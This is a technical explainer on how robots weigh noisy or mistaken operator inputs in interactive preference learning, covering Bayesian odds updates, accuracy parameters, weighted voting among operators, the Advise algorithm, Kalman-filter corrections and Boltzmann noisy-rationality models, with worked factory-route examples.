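# Modelling unreliable human feedback in interactive preference learning for robots

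## What does a robot learn from an operator's inputs, and why are some of them wrong?

In interactive preference learning, a robot learns what its human operator wants by using the operator's reactions to its behaviour, instead of a goal that an engineer wrote beforehand. Anything the operator tells the robot is an input, such as a choice between two options, a point on a map, a push on a robot arm, or a "right" or "wrong". Researchers have applied these methods to factory vehicles, search drones, home robots and exoskeletons. Inputs are scarce because each one takes the operator's time, and some of them are wrong. The robot therefore needs a rule for how far to trust each input, which usually depends on one or two numbers in a mathematical model of the operator.

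A transport robot in a factory has to carry parts from a storage area to the assembly line. The short route takes 60 seconds and includes 20 metres through an area full of pedestrians. The long route takes 90 seconds and has no pedestrians. The robot shows both routes on a map, and the operator picks the long one.

In *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning* (Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 2020), 31 people each drew traffic rules on the map of a simulated factory, then chose between two routes up to 20 times. The screen showed each route's travel time and the rules it broke. Later studies still use pairwise comparisons. In *CRED* (2026), 25 people compared pairs of robot movements, some of them routes across a campus-like setting where driving over grass might use more energy.

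### Features, weights and belief

To learn anything general from the operator's choice, the robot needs a description of the routes. A feature is a measurable property of a place or route, such as seconds of travel or metres through the busy area. A reward weight is a number saying how much the operator values one unit of a feature, and it is negative where the operator dislikes the feature. Work in this field commonly assumes that the reward of a route is a weighted sum:

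reward = w₁ × φ₁ + w₂ × φ₂ + …

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the features and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. Wilde and colleagues write the sum as a cost in seconds, which only reverses the signs. The operator never states the weights, and most people would struggle to, so the robot has to infer them.

Suppose the weight of time is fixed at −1 per second and only two candidates remain for the other weight. A metre among pedestrians is as bad as half a second of delay under the low-penalty weights and two seconds under the high-penalty weights.

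| Route | Time | Metres among pedestrians | Reward, low-penalty weights | Reward, high-penalty weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60 s | 20 | −70 | −100 |
| Long | 90 s | 0 | −90 | −90 |

The robot's belief is the set of probabilities it currently assigns to the candidates. Let it start at even odds. The likelihood of an input is the probability that the operator would give it if a particular candidate were the true one. If the robot assumes that operators pick the better route nine times in ten, the answer "long" has a likelihood of 0.9 under the high-penalty weights and 0.1 under the low-penalty weights. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, multiplies the old odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods:

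new odds = old odds × (likelihood under high-penalty weights ÷ likelihood under low-penalty weights)

That gives 1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, or odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the high-penalty weights, a probability of 90%. The factor of 9 is p/(1 − p), so it depends only on the assumed accuracy, p = 0.9. Another answer favouring the same weights would raise the odds to 81 to 1 if the operator's errors on the two questions are independent, and an answer the other way would return them to even. On the log-odds scale, multiplication becomes addition, so each input adds or subtracts its own amount of evidence.

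A real planner has many more candidates to compare. *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2019) tested a Bayesian route planner on factory maps with 26 to 52 constraints, each with an unknown weight. The odds between any two candidates still change by the same rule.

### The kinds of input

A choice between two routes is the easiest input to interpret because it shows exactly what the operator turned down, but it carries little information. Bıyık (2022) calls this an important limitation in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, a Stanford thesis on learning from comparisons. A demonstration shows the robot an action at every moment, while a comparison yields a single verdict on two whole movements. But people often give poor demonstrations, because remote control is hard or the robot has too many joints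 to steer at once. A choice also doesn't show the operator's reasons. Some participants in the 2020 factory study turned down a route because it broke a major rule and a minor one together. They would have accepted a breach of the minor rule alone, but the planner couldn't infer that from their choice.

*Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments* (Ray, Pandey and Ahmed, 2026) describes RINAO, a drone interface for wilderness search and rescue. The operator marks places on a map that the aircraft should visit or avoid. The software divides the map into grid cells, and each cell's reward is again a weighted sum of features, such as closeness to trails, roads and water. A "visit" point is evidence that the cell's reward is high. The operator isn't choosing between displayed options, so the model needs an assumption about how strongly an operator must feel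 about a cell before marking it. Operators differ a good deal in how much they mark. Of the ten public safety experts who tried the interface, one entered six points and another entered 190.

When an operator physically corrects a robot arm, they push it for a moment at one point in its movement, and the robot has to infer how the rest of the movement should change. In one method, described in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), the robot bends its planned path smoothly through the corrected position, then assumes that the operator prefers this path to those that other pushes would have produced. *QuickLAP* (2025) combines such corrections with speech and treats the operator's accompanying remark as evidence about how the weights should shift.

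When operators tell a robot "right" or "wrong", they may be judging how well it did relative to what they expected. Jeon and colleagues point to experiments in which people rewarded and punished a robot this way. If so, "wrong" means worse than the route the operator had in mind, which the robot may never have seen. A robot that takes "wrong" to mean "this route is bad" will mark down a decent route because the operator hoped for a better one.

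Jeon and colleagues describe each of these inputs as a choice from a set of options, where each option corresponds to some robot behaviour. Even pressing the off switch is a choice, because the operator prefers a robot that stops where it is to whatever it was about to do. Every input therefore gets a likelihood, and the robot can multiply the likelihoods into a single belief. However, with a push or a verdict, the robot's designer has to guess what other options the operator had, and a bad guess leads to bad inference.

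### Why an input can look wrong

The simplest cause is a slip, where the operator knows which route is better but clicks on the other one. Robotics researchers often study slips with simulated people. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) flipped a simulated teacher's answers at random, 10% of them in one test and 15% in another. These slips are as likely on obvious questions as on hard ones, so they produce answers "that no reward function can explain", although a single slip often does fit some set of weights. In the factory case, a mistaken click on the short route fits the low-penalty weights perfectly and conflicts only with the operator's other answers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) simulated a longer list of faults, adapted from the 2021 benchmark B-Pref: random choice, short-sighted judgement, accidental mistakes, skipped questions and ties. Because the experimenters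 choose the error rates in such tests, the results show how a given rate affects a learning method, but not how often real people slip.

A nearly indifferent operator, by contrast, has hardly any preference to report. Evidence of how people answer in this case is limited. *DAPPER* (2025) showed five participants 105 pairs of videos of a simulated four-legged robot and asked which robot came closer to a reference video in body height and tilt. Participants could also say they couldn't decide, which they did about 60% of the time on the closest pairs and never once the difference was large enough. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time even on close pairs, and always right on clearly different ones. If the interface had forced a choice and the undecided participants had guessed, accuracy on the closest pairs would have been between about 62% and 70%. An interface without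 a "can't decide" button therefore makes some indifferent answers look like errors.

Operators can also misunderstand the interface. Two of the ten experts who tried RINAO found some of its inputs confusing, because it offers several ways to express the same wish. When the task was to search a southern valley, one operator drew a no-fly zone over the northern valley, several told the drone to go inside the southern one, and another told it not to go inside the northern one. The algorithm treats these inputs equally, but a newcomer would be unlikely to guess that, and most of the experts had spent less than an hour with the system. Ray and colleagues hope that better training will help. Another idea is to explain the question itself. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compared preference questions with and without an introduction naming the feature that the robot was unsure about.

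Finally, the operator may have a good reason that the robot has no feature for. In 2019, Wilde and colleagues gave the example of a warehouse operator who prefers different routes on different weekdays, or who wants robots to keep out of some area for a while. Such a person "would appear erratic to the learner". The RINAO experts cared about peaks and ridges, which the map database did not contain. A missing feature can do more damage than random noise. In an experiment from the 2022 paper *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a robot that lacked one of three relevant features performed worse as it received more answers, because it interpreted every answer using only the two features it had. Designers have since tried to make features easier to add. RINAO, for example, lets operators draw new areas on the map and refer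 to them.

The robot cannot determine from a single answer which of these causes produced it. It can only detect that the answer disagrees with the weights it estimates to be probable. Suppose it asks the factory question once a day for a week. The operator picks the long route from Monday to Friday and the short one at the weekend, when the busy area is empty. All seven answers are right, but the robot has no feature for the day of the week. The best single set of weights therefore agrees with only five of them, and the robot would estimate the operator's accuracy at 71%.

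Accuracy in these models measures how well a person's answers fit a formula. Wilde and colleagues define it, in the 2019 paper, as the probability that an answer agrees with the assumed cost function. The *DAPPER* figures also measure agreement with a formula. Participants could weigh height against tilt as they liked, but the answer key gave both the same weight, so some of the recorded mistakes may have been differences of opinion. Conversely, an operator who believes that clicking on a route rejects it will get every answer backwards but look perfectly reliable, because reversed answers are consistent with reversed weights.

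### When the robot treats every input as certain

The simplest approach is to assume that operators make no errors. The likelihoods then become 1 and 0, and each answer becomes a hard constraint on the weights. In the factory case, the long route takes 30 seconds longer and avoids 20 metres of travel among pedestrians. An operator who picks it must count each of those metres as at least 1.5 seconds of delay, so the robot rules out every candidate weight below 1.5. The next answer rules out more candidates, and soon only a small region remains.

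The planner in the 2020 study learned quickly in this way. Travel times on the study's tasks fell by about 14% on average within 20 answers, and 30 of the 31 participants accepted at least one route that departed from their original rules.

Now suppose the operator's true penalty is 2 seconds per metre, but the operator clicks on the short route by mistake. The robot deletes everything above 1.5, including the true value. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio is 0, so the odds on the true weights become 0, and no number of correct answers can raise them again. If a later pair of routes breaks even at 1.2 seconds per metre, the operator's correct answer is compatible with the remaining candidates, and the robot settles somewhere between 1.2 and 1.5 with no sign of an error. If the pair breaks even at 1.8, the correct answer deletes every remaining candidate.

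This last outcome occurred for 4 of the 31 participants, whose answers about different delivery tasks contradicted one another. More participants may well have given inaccurate answers. As Wilde and colleagues note, an empty set of weights proves that some answer did not fit the model, but answers can fail to fit without emptying the set. Their algorithm could not reveal a contradiction within a single delivery task, because it stopped before the set could become empty. The 14% gain in travel time does not show that the answers were accurate either, because a robot that had wrongly learned to ignore a pedestrian area would also arrive sooner.

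Wilde and colleagues defend the error-free model because a probabilistic one, though more robust, would usually need more answers. Their 2019 Bayesian planner nevertheless allows for mistakes, and it reduces to the error-free model when the accuracy p is exactly 1. RINAO, from 2026, also allows for mistakes, by adding an accuracy parameter to its designers' earlier method. With p below 1, a wrong answer lowers the probability of the true weights but not to zero, so later answers can raise it again. Correct answers also count for less, so the designer has to balance tolerance for mistakes against speed of learning.

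## How does an accuracy parameter set the weight of one answer?

The fixed-accuracy model describes the operator with a single number, the accuracy p. If the robot asks about routes A and B, an answer of "A" multiplies the odds on A by p/(1 − p), just as the operator's choice did in the factory example. On the log-odds scale this is an addition:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(p/(1 − p))

An answer of "B" subtracts the same amount. The formula contains no information about the routes, so choosing a 60-second route over a 61-second one counts as much as choosing it over a ten-minute one, unless the designer lets p vary with the difficulty of the question.

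| Accuracy p | Factor on the odds, p/(1 − p) | Shift in log-odds | Unanimous answers needed to go from even odds to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 0.85 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.39 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 | 1 |

The shift grows slowly at first and then steeply as p increases. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.7 adds 0.44, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.40. A designer who enters 0.99 instead of 0.9 for a "reliable" operator more than doubles the weight of every answer.

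At p = 0.5 the operator's answer has no effect, because both answers are equally likely whatever the operator wants. At p = 1 the shift is infinite, so no number of answers from less trusted operators can outweigh one answer from this operator. A designer can set p = 1 by accident, because an operator who answers all ten test questions correctly has a measured accuracy of 1.

When p is below 0.5, the shift is negative and answers count in reverse. At p = 0.2 it is −1.39, so an "A" from this operator counts the same as a "B" from an operator at 0.8. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, simulated both kinds of operator and found that a program playing Pac-Man learned almost equally well from either. Because the program also received a score from the game, it could detect that an operator was usually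 wrong. A robot that has only the operator's answers lacks this check. Wilde and colleagues assume that p is above 0.5 in their 2019 factory planner.

Their planner groups together all the reward weights that lead to the same best route, and some groups contain both weights that favour A and weights that favour B. Under such a mixed group, the planner gives each answer a likelihood of one half. With p = 0.9, an answer of "A" then raises the odds of a group that favours A relative to a mixed group by a factor of 1.8, and the odds of a mixed group relative to one that favours B by a factor of 5. Multiplying the two gives the usual factor of 9 between a group that favours A and one that favours B.

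If the robot offers more than two routes, a right answer is less likely to come from luck and so carries more weight. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), a paper on combining the answers of language models, uses a formula that makes the shift for K options ln((K − 1) × p/(1 − p)), provided that all the wrong options are equally likely. With four routes and p = 0.7, each wrong route has a probability of 0.1, and the chosen route gains a factor of 7 over each other route. Even an accuracy of 0.4 is informative here, because guessing would give 0.25.

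### Repeated answers

Suppose the operator answers the question n times and says "A" on k of those occasions. If A is truly better, the likelihood of this record is p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). If B is better, it is (1 − p)^k × p^(n − k). Dividing one by the other leaves (p/(1 − p))^(2k − n), so with even starting odds:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^(n − 2k))

The probability that A is correct depends only on the number of answers for A minus the number for B. With p = 0.8, two answers for A and none for B give odds of 4² = 16 to 1, or 94%. Splits of six to four and 51 to 49 give the same result. But an operator who was right 80% of the time would almost never split a hundred answers as evenly as 51 to 49, so that record is strong evidence that p is not 0.8. A robot with a fixed p cannot draw that conclusion. It still assigns A a probability of 94%, because the other 98 answers cancel out.

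A more accurate operator's answers each count for more and cancel each other less often. An operator with accuracy p gives, on average, 2p − 1 more right answers than wrong ones per question, so each question shifts the log-odds in the right direction by an average of (2p − 1) × ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.34 at p = 0.7 and 1.76 at p = 0.9. One question to the operator with p = 0.9 is therefore worth about five to the operator with p = 0.7, although a single answer has only 2.6 times the weight.

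Raising the error rate from 10% to 20% cuts the average evidence per question from 1.76 to 0.83. Wilde and colleagues saw a similar drop in their 2019 simulations, in which the planner could put up to 30 questions to a simulated operator on maps of a real factory. The planner's belief in the true weights passed one half in at least 80% of runs when the operator's accuracy was 0.9, and in 42% when it was 0.8.

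### Several operators

When operators differ in accuracy, the robot weights each operator's answer by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is that operator's accuracy, and picks the option with the larger total weight. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, attribute this rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that no other way of combining the votes is wrong less often. The rule is still standard. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) proves the result again for two-option questions, and *Beyond Majority Voting* notes that the rule becomes an ordinary majority vote when everyone is equally accurate.

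If two operators with an accuracy of 0.7 choose the short route and one with an accuracy of 0.9 chooses the long one, the first two answers have a weight of 0.85 each (1.69 in total when added before rounding) and the third has a weight of 2.20. The long route leads by 0.50, although a simple majority would favour the short one. This lead corresponds to odds of 1.65 to 1, or a probability of 62%, for the long route.

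With these three people, the robot's decision always follows the 0.9 operator, because the other two together can't outweigh that vote. The robot is right 90% of the time, against 87% for a majority vote. The other two still affect the probability that a given decision is right, which is 98% if all three agree and 90% if the two split. If the two chose the short route and a fourth operator at 0.7 joined them, the short route would become the more probable answer, at 59%.

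The calculation assumes that A and B start out equally likely and that the operators' errors are independent. The first assumption is easy to drop, because the robot can add the log-odds of any other starting belief to the sum. Berend and Kontorovich call the second the only truly restrictive one. If the two operators at 0.7 chose the short route because they had read the same outdated map, the second answer adds nothing to the first, and the true odds in favour of the long route are closer to 9 ÷ 2.33, or 3.9 to 1. Similarly, if one operator answers twice and is only repeating the first answer from memory, the second answer should not change the odds.

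### Advise: verdicts of "right" and "wrong"

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to verdicts in *Policy Shaping* (2013). Their algorithm, Advise, is for reinforcement learning, in which a robot or program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. An operator also tells it "right" or "wrong" after some of its actions. The researchers call the accuracy parameter p "consistency" and write it as C. They assume that the operator knows the best action and that errors arise between what the operator means and what the program receives.

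Let Δ be the number of "right" verdicts on an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is a good one is then:

p^Δ / (p^Δ + (1 − p)^Δ)

Dividing the top and bottom by p^Δ gives the net-count formula, with Δ in place of 2k − n. This version treats each action separately. If only one action can be best, praise for one counts against the rest, and the probability that an action is best is proportional to (p/(1 − p))^Δ.

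Advise then multiplies each of these probabilities by the probability that the robot would choose the same action from its own experience (its policy), and rescales the products to sum to 1. Suppose a robot must choose between three aisles, and p = 0.8. The operator has twice said "right" when it took aisle A and once said "wrong" when it took aisle B. The robot's own experience favours B.

| Aisle | Δ | Probability from verdicts | Robot's own policy | Combined |
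|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| B | −1 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| C | 0 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

Three verdicts reverse the robot's preference. With p = 0.6, the same verdicts would raise aisle A to only 42%, ahead of B at 31%. Where the operator has given no verdicts, every Δ is 0 and the robot follows its own policy.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated operator on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. The rival methods turned each verdict into a bonus or penalty, and the researchers had to tune its size and its influence over time by hand. When the operator judged every action and was always right, Advise achieved 77% of the greatest possible gain over unaided learning in Pac-Man and 45% in Frogger, while the best rival achieved 58% and 16%. When the operator judged half of the actions with an accuracy of 0.8, Advise did worse than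 the best rival in Pac-Man (13% against 25%) but better in Frogger (22% against 9%).

A test on a larger Frogger board, with 33,360 possible situations, gives stronger evidence for the parameter. With their old settings, the competing methods hardly helped, while Advise still sped up learning. A designer can carry p over to a new task because it describes only the operator, whereas a bonus has to suit both the operator and the game.

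*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) replaced the simulated operator with 26 people, who watched videos of Pac-Man games and judged the moves. The researchers set p to 0.7 for everyone. On one board, the program averaged 426 points per game without help, 444 with feedback from a simulated expert and 462 with feedback from people. On the other board, it averaged 354, 372 and 413.

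People did better than the expert because the expert marked every departure from its one way of winning as wrong, while people approved of other winning moves too. The expert never made an error by its own standard, so its true p depends on whether "right" means the expert's move or any good move. Cederborg and colleagues also admit that treating answers as independent is only an approximation, since a person who misjudges a move once may well misjudge it again.

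Yamagata and colleagues extended Advise by giving each operator a separate p and multiplying the results together, which is another form of the weighted vote from the previous section. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) also extended it in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using four simulated operators, with accuracies from 0.3 to 0.9, to help a program control the blood sugar of simulated diabetes patients. For one simulated adult, the operators' verdicts on randomly chosen actions raised the time in the healthy range from 61% to 80%. Both teams estimate p from the feedback itself, and neither has yet tested its version with people.

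Surveys classify Advise differently. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, list it among methods that treat feedback as a reward, although Advise never converts feedback into a reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a way of labelling actions directly, which matches the formula.

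### Better advice or more of it?

Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, varied the accuracy and frequency of advice separately. A simulated robot had to wipe a table, moving a cup out of the way, while a second program that had already learned the task suggested its next action. The second program gave advice on 25% to 100% of occasions, and its advice was right 25% to 100% of the time.

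Accuracy mattered far more than how often the adviser spoke. When the robot received advice on a quarter of the occasions, an accuracy of 0.75 or 0.8 left it little better off than learning alone, while 0.95 was almost as good as perfect advice. More frequent advice didn't make up for poor advice, and at 0.75 the robot's total reward fell slightly as the adviser spoke more often. One wrong move in this task, such as reaching for the sponge while holding the cup, could end the attempt with a penalty.

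Advice with an accuracy of 0.75 is still useful. The net-count formula gives each answer a weight of 1.10, and a few answers that agree are strong evidence. The robot in this experiment had no such formula and did not use the adviser's accuracy to discount the advice. Cruz and colleagues did have some robots ignore a share of the advice at random, and when the adviser was often wrong, the robots that followed only a quarter of it did best. Ignoring advice at random protects the robot from bad advice but discards good advice at the same rate, whereas Advise keeps a count of the verdicts, so correct ones can outweigh wrong ones.

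Even in a tally of answers, an adviser's accuracy would matter more than how often they answer. An answer from an adviser with 0.95 accuracy adds 2.65 of log-odds on average, and one from an adviser with 0.75 accuracy adds 0.55, so the less accurate adviser would have to answer almost five times as often to be equally useful.

### Corrections that are off by an amount

A push on a robot arm usually goes a little too far or not far enough, so the designer needs a parameter for the typical size of the error. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, use a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate from noisy measurements. The filter stores a best estimate of each reward weight and a variance for the uncertainty in that estimate. The designer also assumes a noise variance, which is the average squared error in the operator's corrections.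 With a larger noise variance, each correction changes the estimates less, just as a lower p reduces the effect of each answer.

In the simplest case there is one reward weight, and each correction points directly to a value for it. The robot then moves its estimate part of the way towards that value, and the fraction it moves is the gain:

gain = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

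The variance is then multiplied by (1 − gain). If the designer assumes no noise, the gain is 1 and the robot adopts whatever the first correction implies, with no uncertainty left. If the assumed noise is very large, the gain is close to 0 and the robot hardly changes its estimate.

In Losey and O'Malley's example, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee and must learn whether its operator minds it passing over a table. The true weight for the table is −1, and the robot starts with an estimate of 0 and a variance of 1, as in their simulations. The operator pushes the arm away from the table, and the push implies a weight of −1. With an assumed noise variance of 0.25, the gain is 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8, so the estimate moves to −0.8 and the variance falls to 0.2. After a second push that implies −1, the gain is only 0.2 ÷ 0.45 = 0.44, and the estimate reaches −0.89. With a noise variance of 4, the first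 push would have moved the estimate only to −0.2.

The gain also depends on the variance of the robot's current estimate. In one of their simulations, the robot began with an estimate of 0.9 for a second weight, whose true value was 1, and the variance of that estimate was 0.01. A push that implied −1 for that weight would have a gain of 0.04 and would lower the estimate only to 0.83. Each push still adds the same amount of evidence if evidence is measured in reciprocals of variance, which add up as log-odds do. The robot's starting belief about the table contributes 1, and every push contributes 4 regardless of what came before.

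A mistaken push distorts the estimate more here than a wrong answer does in the fixed-accuracy model. If the operator's third push goes the wrong way and implies +1, the table estimate moves from −0.89 to −0.31. If it implies +5, the estimate moves to +0.92. Larger errors move the estimate further because the filter assumes a bell-shaped error distribution, in which large mistakes almost never happen. In the fixed-accuracy model, a wrong answer to a two-option question shifts the log-odds by at most ln(p/(1 − p)).

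The full method has to convert a change in the arm's path into a change in the weights, and some corrections give no information about a given weight. In Losey and O'Malley's example, when the laptop is too far from the arm, no small push changes how close the coffee comes to it, so the gain for the laptop's weight is zero however careful the operator is. To allow for operators who change their minds, the method also adds a little variance before each correction, which keeps the gain from shrinking to zero.

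In their simulations, the operator corrected only the point on each path that was furthest from where it should be. The errors in these corrections were lopsided, although the filter assumes symmetric errors. The filter still learned faster than the usual method, which moves every weight by the same preset fraction. The researchers had matched that fraction to the filter's average gain, so the advantage probably came from taking larger steps on uncertain weights and smaller ones on settled weights. They did not test the filter with people. Later methods, such as *QuickLAP* from 2025, combine corrections with speech.

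## How does noisy rationality treat easy and hard choices differently?

An operator comparing a 60-second route with a 61-second one could easily pick the slower route by mistake, but would rarely do so if the slower route took ten minutes. The fixed-accuracy model ignores this difference. Noisy-rationality models build it into the likelihood of each answer. The most common of them is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × reward):

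P(option) = exp(β × its reward) / (sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options)

With two options, A and B, only the reward of A minus the reward of B matters. If this difference is d, then:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × d))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that passes through one half when d is 0 and approaches 1 as d grows. At β = 1, an operator picks the better option with probability 0.55 if the difference d is 0.2, 0.73 if it is 1 and 0.95 if it is 3. The designer no longer specifies an accuracy, because β and the question determine it.

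Psychologists call this formula the Luce–Shepard rule, economists call it the multinomial logit, and statisticians call the two-option case the Bradley–Terry model. Bıyık says it is routinely used in learning from comparisons. It is also the standard model for training language models on people's choices between outputs, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026).

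At β = 0, every option is equally probable and the robot learns nothing from an answer, as with p = 0.5. As β tends to infinity, the operator always picks the best option, however small its advantage, so each answer becomes a hard constraint, as in the error-free model. A negative β describes someone who tends to pick worse options, like an operator with p below 0.5. Unlike p, β has a unit. If the robot measures reward in seconds of delay, the unit of β is 1/second.

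In the factory example, the long route is 10 seconds better than the short one under the high-penalty weights and 20 seconds worse under the low-penalty weights. With β = 0.1 per second, the answer "long" has a likelihood of 0.73 under the high-penalty weights and 0.12 under the low-penalty weights, so it shifts even odds to 6.1 to 1 in favour of the high penalty. The answer "short" would shift them to only 3.3 to 1 in favour of the low penalty, because choosing "short" is a smaller mistake for a high-penalty operator than choosing "long" is for a low-penalty one. With a fixed accuracy of 0.9, either answer would give 9 to 1.

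Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form with Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for a good enough option. They suppose that an operator's average reward falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Many sets of choice probabilities satisfy this condition. The Boltzmann model is the one with maximum entropy, which means it assumes the least beyond the condition itself. A larger ε corresponds to a smaller β.

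The argument supports the formula for a single set of options, but not the assumption that β stays the same from one question to the next. With two options that differ by d, fixing ε fixes the error rate at ε/d. An operator with β = 1 loses 0.27 on average when d is 1. If ε stayed at 0.27, this operator would err on 9% of questions with a difference of 3 and 2.7% of those with a difference of 10. If β stayed at 1 instead, the error rates would be 4.7% and 0.005%. The two predictions differ most for easy questions, where errors are rare and hard to measure.

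### How much one answer can count

Suppose A is better than B by d under one candidate set of weights and worse by d under another. In the Boltzmann model, the answer "A" multiplies the odds in favour of the first candidate by exp(β × d), which adds β × d to the log-odds.

| Reward difference d | Accuracy at β = 1 | Shift in log-odds at β = 1 | Shift at a fixed accuracy of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
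| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 3 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 10 | 2.20 |

The two models agree when the difference is 2.20. Under noisy rationality, an answer counts for less than under the other model when the question is harder, and for more when it is easier. The only limit on how much an answer can count is β times the largest reward difference that the features and weights allow.

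Noisy rationality also lets the robot learn how strongly an operator feels. Suppose A is better than B by 1 under one candidate and by 3 under the other. If the model assumes a fixed accuracy, both candidates predict each answer with the same probability, so the answer can't distinguish between them. In the Boltzmann model at β = 1, the answer "B" has a likelihood of 0.27 under the weaker preference and 0.05 under the stronger one, which raises the odds of the weaker preference by a factor of 5.7. The answer "A" raises the odds of the stronger preference by a factor of only 1.3. An operator who sometimes picks B therefore probably has only a weak preference for A.

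The drawback is that one surprising answer to an easy question can outweigh many answers to hard ones. Suppose an operator correctly answers nine questions in which the two candidate weights rank the routes in opposite order, each with a difference of 1. The log-odds on the true weights reach 9, or about 8,100 to 1. Then the operator clicks on the wrong route in a question with a difference of 10. The log-odds fall to −1, so the robot now assigns the wrong weights 2.7 times the probability of the true ones. With a fixed accuracy of 0.9, the same ten answers would leave odds of 43 million to 1 in favour of the true weights.

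The robot would be right to revise its estimate of the operator's preferences if operators erred only because options were close. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, a mistake of this size occurs about once in 22,000 answers, so a deliberate choice is the better explanation. But misclicks are as likely on easy questions as on hard ones, and an operator who misclicks once in a hundred answers will make a mistake of this size fairly soon. Some designers therefore combine both kinds of noise in one model, as Ray and colleagues do in RINAO.

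### Akrour's threshold

In 2013, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Interactive Robot Education*, proposed a model in which operators make mistakes only when two behaviours are close in value. If the difference d is smaller than a threshold δ, the probability of choosing A is:

P(A) = 1/2 + d/(2δ)

The operator is always right when the difference exceeds the threshold δ. With δ = 2, the accuracy is 0.55 at a difference of 0.2 and 0.75 at a difference of 1, almost the same as in the Boltzmann model with β = 1. At a difference of 3, the accuracy is 1, compared with 0.95 in the Boltzmann model.

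This small gap matters a great deal in Bayesian inference. A mistake beyond the threshold has a likelihood of 0 under the true weights, so the robot rules them out for good. Akrour and colleagues point out that a single abnormally large mistake could stop the robot from finding weights that fit all the other answers. They therefore let δ vary from answer to answer, with every value between 0 and a maximum M equally likely, and average over it. For a difference between 0 and M, this gives:

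P(A) = 1/2 + d/(2M) × (1 + ln(M/d))

With M = 4, a mistake on a question with a difference of 3 has a probability of 1.7%. A mistake on a question with a difference larger than M still has zero probability, so the averaging protects the robot only if M is large enough. But M has a practical advantage over β because it is in the same units as the reward. A designer can decide, for instance, that nobody will confuse two behaviours whose values differ by more than half of the largest possible difference.

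The researchers tried the method on a small wheeled robot that had to drive up to another robot. They acted as the operators, touching the first robot's front or back sensors to say whether each attempt was better or worse than the best so far. In all five runs, the robot reached its target after five answers. In one run, the operator made a mistake on the third answer, favouring an attempt that spent much less time at the target. The robot then gave its highest weight to having nothing in sight, but it recovered after the next answer. Five runs on such a simple task are too few to show how often the method would recover from mistakes.

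In a second test, on a grid of 25 cells, the same simulated operator made more mistakes when the robot assumed a larger M. The robot then gave each answer less weight, so it learned more slowly and kept asking about poor attempts that were hard to tell apart. When accuracy depends on the difficulty of the question, the observed error rate depends on which questions the robot asks as well as on the operator.

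Human data do not show which curve is better. In the *DAPPER* study, participants were always right when the two videos differed clearly. This fits a threshold, but it also fits a Boltzmann model with a high β, because 105 judgments from each of five people are too few to reveal an error rate of one in a thousand. The 2026 robot studies discussed below use the Boltzmann form.

### Why choices alone cannot reveal β

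In the Boltzmann formula, β appears only multiplied by reward. Doubling β and halving every reward weight therefore leaves every likelihood unchanged. Under the high-penalty weights, each second subtracts 1 from the reward and each metre among pedestrians subtracts 2, so the long route's reward is higher by 10. With β = 0.1, the operator chooses it 73% of the time. Halving the penalties to 0.5 and 1 reduces the difference to 5, and β = 0.2 again gives 73%.

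*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), a paper on inferring what players in competitive games want, calls this a "multiplicative scale ambiguity". A careful player with little at stake makes the same choices as a careless player with a lot at stake. More data can't help because both explanations predict the same answers to every question.

The ambiguity often doesn't matter for route planning, because the best route depends only on the ratio between the weights, and a metre is as bad as two seconds under both explanations. It matters when a designer wants to compare two operators' reliability or add their rewards together. If one operator's choices are more consistent than the other's, the robot can't tell whether that operator cares more or answers more carefully.

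The ambiguity grows if β can change from question to question. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that many different rewards can then fit the same choice probabilities, provided that each puts every compared pair in the right order. If an operator picks the long route 73% of the time, its reward advantage could be 1 with β = 1, or 10 with β = 0.1. If operators may also habitually favour certain options, any set of rewards can fit the data.

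Designers get round the ambiguity by adding information that the choices do not contain:

- **Fix β.** According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the usual two-option model sets β to 1. If the weights can take any size, their size then represents both how much the operator cares and how carefully they choose, and contradictory answers make all the weights shrink.
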